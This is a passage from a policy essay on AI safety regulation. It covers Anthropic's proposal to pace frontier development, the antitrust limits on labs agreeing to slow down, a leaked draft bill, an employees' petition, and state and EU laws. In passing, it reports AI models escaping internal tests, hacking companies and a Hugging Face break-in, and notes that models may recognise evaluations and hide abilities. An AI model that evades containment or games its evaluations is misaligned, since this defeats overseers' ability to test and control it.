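He did not propose to halt training. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time on alignment. His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
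- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

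Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, which he would not say of Sam Altman or Elon Musk. He also agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf described the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and predicted that Anthropic would revise them whenever they got in its way.

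The plan could help Anthropic. If the government required every lab to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, Anthropic's rivals would have to change more than Anthropic would. A limit on speed would tend to keep the labs in their current order, with Anthropic in front. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026), who writes about technology companies' strategies, allowed that the call for a slower pace might be sincere, but thought the labs would also benefit strategically from having time to deal with the overhangs that their advancing models had created.

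"All" is probably too strong, though. Talks between governments about China offer Anthropic no obvious advantage over OpenAI. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the plan, and they would have had little reason to welcome one that mainly helped Anthropic beat them. Their support fits better with the idea that a slowdown would suit the leading companies as a group, and it also fits the possibility that the two men were worried.

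Karpf objects to self-regulation, whoever gains from it, because it lacks government enforcement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf answered that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expected the evaluators' relationship with AI companies to be closer to that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after Andersen had approved its books. He would rather see existing law enforced, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who had argued that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

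Amodei asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory, so calling his plan pure self-regulation is unfair. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a note introducing his article, is right that bank supervision works only because the government can impose a serious penalty. An evaluator who discovers a broken promise can do little unless someone else has the power to act on it.

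### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

An AI company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, but agreeing with its competitors to slow down together can raise legal difficulties. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by considering whether the agreement does more harm than good to competition.

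If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would wait longer for a better product, and each company would save some of the money it spends keeping up with the others. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that a careful company should not lose out to a careless one, but a prosecutor could quote the same words as evidence of a cartel.

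Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, decided in 1978, an engineers' association had prohibited its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. It held that defendants cannot use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is harmful, and that people who believe this should take their case to Congress. AI companies that agree to slow development therefore cannot count on a judge to accept that doing so is safer.

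The labs were worried about this well before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside them that working with competitors could attract antitrust scrutiny in the United States and abroad. It also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI made this promise unilaterally, but if the rival accepted it, the two companies would have an agreement not to compete. In June 2026, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

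An exemption would protect specified agreements from antitrust claims. Depending on its wording, it might cover the exchange of test results, a common standard for releasing models, or a limit on how fast companies develop them. Companies can probably exchange most safety information already if they keep prices and product plans out of it. They would most need protection for an agreement like a limit on speed.

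Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, sought an antitrust exemption for AI before Amodei's essay made the idea prominent. They tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a "narrow" version. How narrow any exemption is depends on which agreements it covers, how long it lasts and whether an official must approve each agreement.

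Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They do not oppose talks about safety, and they offer a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership. Their suspicion has a reasonable basis, because if existing law already permits useful cooperation, an exemption matters mostly for conduct that the law would otherwise forbid. But "ruse" is also a claim about motive, and Anthropic's record does not fit it neatly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that well before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had called on regulators to issue guidance on what kinds of safety coordination they would allow. A company would have little reason to do that if it wanted cover to form a cartel.

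Lawyers who favour a safe harbour, a list of conduct protected from prosecution, reply that legal uncertainty is also harmful, because a cautious company lawyer who cannot tell whether a safety meeting is legal will advise the client not to attend. They add that a safe harbour would have clear limits, since conduct not on the list could still be challenged.

Antitrust specialists seem to prefer clear guidance to immunity from antitrust law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them whether rivals who agree to slow down need special protection. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. One pointed out that agencies can amend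 or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. Another recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber did not name the respondents, so readers cannot check their interests, but one would expect people who wanted to favour the labs to support an exemption, and most opposed it.

Antitrust guidance gives companies limited protection, which strengthens the case for a narrow statute. A business review letter does not stop customers or competitors from suing, and a private plaintiff who wins can recover three times the loss. Companies might rely on a letter to share test results, but they would probably want more protection before agreeing to delay products worth billions of dollars.

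Critics who want binding rules argue that it would be simpler for Congress to order the slowdown itself. Companies that slow down because a statute requires it have not conspired with anyone, and the law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a statute. One of the Chamber's respondents took this view, preferring regulation in advance because the major developers had shown that they would not protect the public by themselves. The drawback is that passing a law takes time. An exemption could help companies slow down in the meantime, but it could also give Congress a reason to abandon the law.

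### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a small number of congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

Anthropic's draft bill infuriated several of the people most worried about AI. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said it made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves and would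 never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim did judge the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model, and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft on X. He said that members of Congress had wanted to see the company's June policy framework as legislation, and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted passed. He added that some ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay, were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn them into law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through Cimino's answers one by one in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*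 (2026). He thought offering such a bill as a starting point, even in September, was a bad sign about what Anthropic would settle for.

The draft federal law would have preempted, or overridden, California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, but not state laws on matters such as child safety. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft went further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

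In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed preemption unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and had said that preemption should be "surgical". Cimino repeated this principle and compared it with federal control of nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation. But he promised to revise the text to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic said it required. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that the bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have removed.

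OpenAI's proposals had drawn a similar complaint. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's framework specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the rest of the system would depend on. Preemption is also a problem in bills that companies did not write. LawAI thought the Great American AI Act, another federal proposal, was the best attempt so far at a national framework, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

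Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

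Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly, as they can when a workplace is dangerous. But he said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody could use the power. Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison counted against the draft. He wrote that occupational safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer and argue about it afterwards. He wanted the same sequence for AI, because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo.

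Anthropic had good reason to fear an official with wide discretion, because the administration had restricted its Fable 5 model four months earlier. Mowshowitz accepted that the government might abuse such a power and called its treatment of Fable 5 terrible. He still thought Anthropic had put its business interests first, which could be true even though the company's fear was reasonable.

The court provisions are hard to reconcile with the open-weight camp's account of Anthropic. Sacks had likened Amodei's plans to a licensing office. Under licensing, a developer has to show that its model is safe, whereas Anthropic's draft required the government to show that a model was dangerous. The draft was also a retreat from Amodei's June proposal to let the government block models that failed independent safety tests. It therefore supports the critics who expected weak rules more than those who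 expected licensing that would keep out competitors.

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

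Cimino replied that Anthropic had copied the threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all the American bills it examined defined catastrophic risk with similar numbers, more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union used a broader definition that includes violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. A disclosure law such as SB 53 uses these numbers to help determine which dangers a company has to plan for and report, but Anthropic's draft uses them to determine whether anyone can stop the company, and it also requires the danger to be imminent.

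Even with the Hugging Face break-in as evidence, the Commerce Department would have struggled to convince a court in July that a billion-dollar disaster was imminent. The break-in persuaded Amodei that the whole industry should slow down, but by his own account it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He expected a swarm with truly catastrophic abilities to be six to twelve months away.

The critics won some concessions. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and Amodei accepted in a long public reply to Calvin that the company could have handled the draft better. At the end of November, Amodei published an outline for a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.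 A limit set by Congress would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because no company would have to agree to anything with a rival. Karpf's objection would still apply to the outline, because he thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation.

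## The companies' defence of their safety proposals

Anthropic has answered the charge of capture at greater length than any other large lab. Amodei wrote three long replies in the summer of 2026: an essay in June, a statement on open-weight models in July and a post on X in August. The best version of his defence rests on what the proposals would do, so it does not require anyone to trust Anthropic. Outsiders can test for the dangers, small companies are exempt, and slowing the most capable models helps all the developers behind them. Scientists with no product to sell give the same warnings.

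### Hazards that outsiders can check

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The July break-in at Hugging Face is harder for a sceptic to dismiss as advertising, because the victim discovered it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. Anthropic's models had also escaped internal tests and hacked companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

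These incidents are good evidence that the hazard is real, but weaker evidence that a test before release can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The international safety report that Yoshua Bengio led, with contributions from 100 experts, found a growing threat from biological weapons and real cyberattacks. But it warned that testing is getting harder because models increasingly notice that they are being studied, as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* describes. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than usual, so it is easier for testers to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

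Amodei himself gave another reason for doubt in a footnote to his June essay. He wrote that under a fixed list of safety requirements, rules that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Anthropic had seen this happen several times with its own voluntary policy. A company can rewrite such a policy more quickly and easily than Congress can rewrite a statute. Amodei made the point to explain why Anthropic had until then asked only for transparency. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, but a critic who disagrees can cite the same footnote against him.

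### The June proposal to test and block models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay.

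Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed requiring large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted version and publish a review of it. The framework offered lawmakers a range of enforcement options. In the main one, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

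Sacks's prediction of long queues fits this version poorly, because the agency would respond to violations instead of issuing permits. A developer might still have to wait for an evaluator, since few qualified ones exist. Anthropic also suggested limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. Lawmakers could combine these limits as they liked, so the June proposal could have produced either a strong regulator or a fairly weak one.

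The framework would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. They would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Eric Miller's ten-person start-up would almost certainly be exempt. The revenue threshold is less than 1% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was on course to earn in August, according to Kahn.

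A revenue exemption does little for a small lab with a rich backer. In July 2026 Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Fortune reported. A lab like that could spend $1 billion a year on research before it sold anything, and the rules would then cover it even without revenue. Anthropic could fairly reply that such a lab can afford an evaluator, and that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small team builds it. But a newcomer probably has to raise billions before it can compete with Anthropic at the frontier. The exemption therefore protects many small developers, but not the few most likely to become Anthropic's rivals.

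The exemption might also shrink. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do, because training a dangerous model may become cheaper. Such a threshold makes sense for safety, but an independent developer could not count on remaining exempt.

### The July statement on open-weight models

Amodei published his statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, three days after the open-weights letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic's absence from the letter had fed the accusation that it used safety to protect its business. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," Amodei wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

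Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would not make anyone safer, because the people likely to misuse a model "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He admitted that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this "has never been my goal".

The admission concedes the critics' economic point. Amodei's rejection of a policy that would have benefited his company is only modest evidence in his favour, because he wrote under pressure and most of the industry already opposed a ban. Nobody has publicly produced a proposal in which Anthropic asked for a ban, and Axios's unnamed source did not single out the company.

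A company can oppose a ban and still support measures that make open release harder. Amodei named three policies he supported, which would affect open developers in very different ways.

He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. This would directly burden Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot. It would impose no requirements on American open developers, but it could still hurt them. China currently dominates the open-weight category, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, so if the controls worked, American startups and universities would have weaker free models to build on.

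He also wants to stop "industrial-scale distillation", which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. The effect on independent developers depends largely on what counts as "industrial-scale". The open letter's signatories called distillation a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation, in a passage that surprised Willison. Amodei agreed that the remedy should be targeted. But after the policy that Konwinski criticised, small developers have some reason to fear that a crackdown would reach beyond China. Critics also told Axios that Anthropic was an awkward messenger because it had settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. That charge of inconsistency does not settle whether large-scale distillation is harmful.

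Mandatory testing could burden developers of open models most. Amodei would apply it to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones, including those from startups and universities. But under the June framework, evaluators would judge a model as deployed, with its safeguards in place. If two models both contained the knowledge needed to make a dangerous pathogen, the closed one might pass because its developer filters requests and monitors users, while the open one might fail because anyone who downloads it can remove the filters.

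Amodei answers that unequal results may reflect unequal risks. He wrote that testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deliver. His answer is persuasive for models that have such abilities, since a test that ignored safeguards would misjudge closed models. It is much less persuasive if the testers set the threshold for danger too low, a mistake that would mostly harm open developers.

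Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government to take part. Until it does, American tests would not stop a Chinese laboratory like Moonshot.

### The August argument that tiered testing helps challengers

Gavin Baker, an investor, said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei's August post was a reply to Baker. According to Ma (2026), Amodei, who seldom uses social media, published the long post on X on Saturday 15 August.

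Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemptions in California's SB 53 and in the failed SB 1047, whose threshold Anthropic had thought too low. He also argued that the testing Anthropic had recommended to the White House and CAISI would delay the leaders more than their challengers, because frontier models would face more rigorous tests. Similarly, he wrote that a limit on the speed of progress, in Anthropic's preferred form, would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up".

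Suppose a challenger is six months behind the leader and both improve at the same rate. If a rule halves the leader's pace and doesn't apply to the challenger, the challenger catches up after a year. The leader would lose revenue, because it can charge high prices only while its model is better than the alternatives. The example is a counterexample to the simplest version of the capture theory, in which strict rules always widen an incumbent's lead.

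But once the challenger catches up, the same limit applies to it. A tiered rule therefore helps a company catch up but stops it from overtaking, which a newcomer with a much better method might otherwise have done. Amodei also supports testing open-weight models "when they get closer to the frontier", so the heavier burden would apply just as an open model became a serious substitute for Claude. And his position on distillation would make catching up harder, because training on a leader's outputs is one of the cheaper ways to do it.

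The argument also depends on rules that do not yet exist in the form Amodei prefers. CSIS found that the more ambitious state bills had failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" had become law. These laws probably spare small companies, as he says, but they can hardly have slowed Anthropic much.

The underlying disagreement is about institutions. Amodei thinks AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because powerful models require so much computing. In his view, open weights help a little but mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips. He thinks fair institutions can spread power more widely, and compared them to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Sacks replied that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize".

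Amodei's comparison works only if the regulator is as independent as a good court. He welcomed Demis Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Stockbroking firms pay for FINRA, so critics who want someone other than the industry to write the rules would probably find the idea alarming.

### Differences among the large labs

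Axios observed that a company's business model can help predict its position on open weights. But OpenAI and Google signed the July letter and Anthropic did not, though all three sell mostly closed models, which is evidence against treating the large labs as a single lobby.

OpenAI may have had its own reason to sign. It had just worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fortune's Emily Forlini suggested the company was worried about officials deciding which models companies could offer. She thought everyone in the debate had a business interest, and some also had a genuine concern.

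The two companies also differed over the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the evaluator in OpenAI's framework could not block deployment, whereas Anthropic proposed eight days later that the government should be able to. Open-weight developers would have more to fear from Anthropic's June plan, while people worried about weak rules would object more to OpenAI's. The difference had narrowed by October, when Anthropic's draft bill set a very high bar for blocking a model.

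### The employees' petition

The day after Amodei's July statement, employees of rival labs published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automating AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

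More than 1,100 people signed the petition at first, and over 1,300 had signed by early August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by company from the evening of 28 July: 546 people at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, including DeepMind. Those were about 10%, 3% and 2% of staff respectively, based on LinkedIn figures. The petition is strong evidence that many well-informed people are worried, but it is not a survey, and nobody knows what the employees who didn't sign think.

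Employees who own shares have a financial interest at stake. Axios reported that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public. Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he had given all seven co-founders equal stakes, and at least five of them signed.

It is less clear whether those shares give their holders a reason to support a slowdown or oppose it. A slowdown at one lab would cost its shareholders money, but a slowdown at every leading lab could benefit the shareholders of all of them, as could Amodei's September plan. The signatures from rival companies are therefore weak evidence against the theory that the petition would help the leading labs as a group.

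A few signatures fit that theory poorly. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence both signed, and both work for challengers, although rich ones. Thinking Machines was also a founding member of Nvidia's alliance for open models.

Signing was also fairly safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. Their employees could therefore sign without defying them, and the request would place no burden on the companies until someone used the tools. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, provided outside help, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort*. Encode was hardly a front for Anthropic, since one of its staff attacked the company's draft bill in October.

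Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, objected that the petition was "softpedaling" the danger. The petition referred to "emerging risks" and never mentioned extinction. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and sensible, because it allowed more people to sign. Either way, people who wanted to frighten Congress into protecting their employers would probably have used stronger language.

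### Warnings from outside the companies

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies today's AI. In September 2026 Bengio said that humanity was "losing control" of the technology, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In November he told CBS News, "We're racing towards huge dangers."

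Bengio is a critic of the frontier AI companies. In an open letter in October, Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to leave them. He wrote that Altman and Amodei had given speeches "very similar to mine" at the UN Security Council the week before. But he thought the companies had not acted as if they believed what they said, and he rejected the argument that each of them must win the race because its rivals are less moral.

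Bengio does have something to gain from public alarm, because it helps him raise money for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He wrote that he had a plan to secure billions more, and his letter was partly an appeal for recruits. His interest differs from Anthropic's, though, because LawZero has no shareholders and he is trying to hire researchers away from the labs.

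Hinton, who used to work at Google, has also criticised the companies. He told CBS News in 2025 that the big companies were "lobbying to get less AI regulation" and should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. In April 2026 he said that huge sums were going into persuading the public that regulation slows progress, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel*.

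In October Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined more than 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI models during tests. Nichols (2026) wrote in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and that the reports would eventually become public. This duty would fall mainly on the labs whose models had been escaping, so it is hard to see as a favour to them.

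Some politicians have reached similar conclusions. In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier labs to agree immediately on a way to pace development. They wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordination was "likely the only" means of preventing a catastrophe.

These warnings help the companies only by making it implausible that the labs invented the danger to sell products or hold off competitors. They do not show that the danger is as great as Bengio thinks. His prestige cannot settle that question, because LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has accused the labs of exaggerating the danger. Nor do the warnings show that Anthropic's rules are the right ones, because Bengio accepts much of Amodei's diagnosis and still wants people to quit Anthropic.

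Independent scientists are sometimes stricter about open models than the companies are. The Logic's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* reports that Hinton has called for a ban on them, a policy Amodei says Anthropic has never sought. An open-weight developer who discounted everything the companies said would still have to answer Hinton.

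## Do the rules and proposals favour large companies?

The American AI safety laws passed so far put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million a year in revenue, and they do not make developers recall published models. The accusation that safety rules shut out small competitors applies better to bills that legislators dropped, parts of Europe's AI Act, and powers the federal government already had.

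### What the laws require

The toughest American proposal, SB 1047, would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote the much lighter SB 53. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match SB 53 closely. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed similar provisions, with outside testing added, in *Senate No. 3228*, a long economic development bill.

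The laws treat fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, in different ways.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Open weights and modified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million; large computing providers | Safety plan, safeguards, outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, ability to shut models down | Shutdown duty limited to copies the developer controls. Developer must also guard against harm from modified versions. Anyone who spends over $10 million fine-tuning a covered model can become its developer |
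| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No recall duty. New report when a developer substantially modifies its model |
| RAISE Act (New York, in force from January 2027) | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a state regulator that can write further rules | No recall duty. An earlier version covered distilled models that cost $5 million or more in computing |
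| EU AI Act (model duties since August 2025) | General-purpose models from about 10^23 operations; heavier duties from 10^25 or by designation. No revenue exemption | Documentation and copyright policy; in the top tier also model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Open-source models exempt from most documentation, but not from copyright duties or the top tier |
| Massachusetts, version OpenAI backed (2026) | Frontier developers | Safety and transparency duties, without mandatory outside testing | No recall duty |
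| Massachusetts, version the Senate passed (2026) | Same thresholds as SB 53 | SB 53's duties plus risk reports every 180 days, a yearly audit and outside evaluations every 120 days | No recall duty. Release of weights counts as deployment |

SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models was among its most controversial provisions. Open-weight developers could not have complied with earlier versions, but the final text applied only to copies they controlled. They would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent modified versions from causing a catastrophe. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

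Under the Massachusetts text, a startup that downloads a frontier model and spends $5,000 adapting it does not become a frontier developer, so the law does not apply to it. The text counts the computing power used in fine-tuning towards the 10^26 threshold, but its definition of a developer covers only a person who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power. Much of this wording comes from SB 53, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

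The same text settles part of the argument about marginal risk against open developers. It excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend a release by showing that the information is in a library, but not by showing that an earlier open model gave the same answer. Without this limit, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

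Europe's law is harder on challengers. It has no revenue exemption, and its top tier starts at a tenth of the American computing threshold. The AI Act exempts open-source models from most paperwork, but not in the top tier, so the French open-weight developer Mistral could owe the same kinds of duties as Google once one of its models reached that tier. Companies that modify someone else's model get more protection. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally become responsible for the model only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

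In May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, all from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that in practice SB 53's main duties would cover only those two companies. If so, Anthropic endorsed a law whose main duties bound two rivals but not itself. But outsiders can only estimate how much computing a lab has used, and Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so it evidently expected the law to apply to it.

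Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for nearly the opposite of the reason startups had complained about it. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". A legislature that took his advice would have to regulate more small developers. Michigan's bill comes closer to doing so. It would cover a model that cost just over $5 million in computing if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for models in the previous year. This rule is apparently aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1.

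### What a $2 million bill would do

Suppose a safety law costs every company $2 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a company earning $10 million, 0.4% for one earning $500 million, and about 0.003% for Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August. Without an exemption, the law could easily put the smallest company out of business but would have almost no effect on Anthropic's finances.

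If companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, the $10 million company pays nothing, and no company pays more than 0.4% of its revenue. A company at the threshold still pays 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic does, but 0.4% is unlikely to decide which of them survives.

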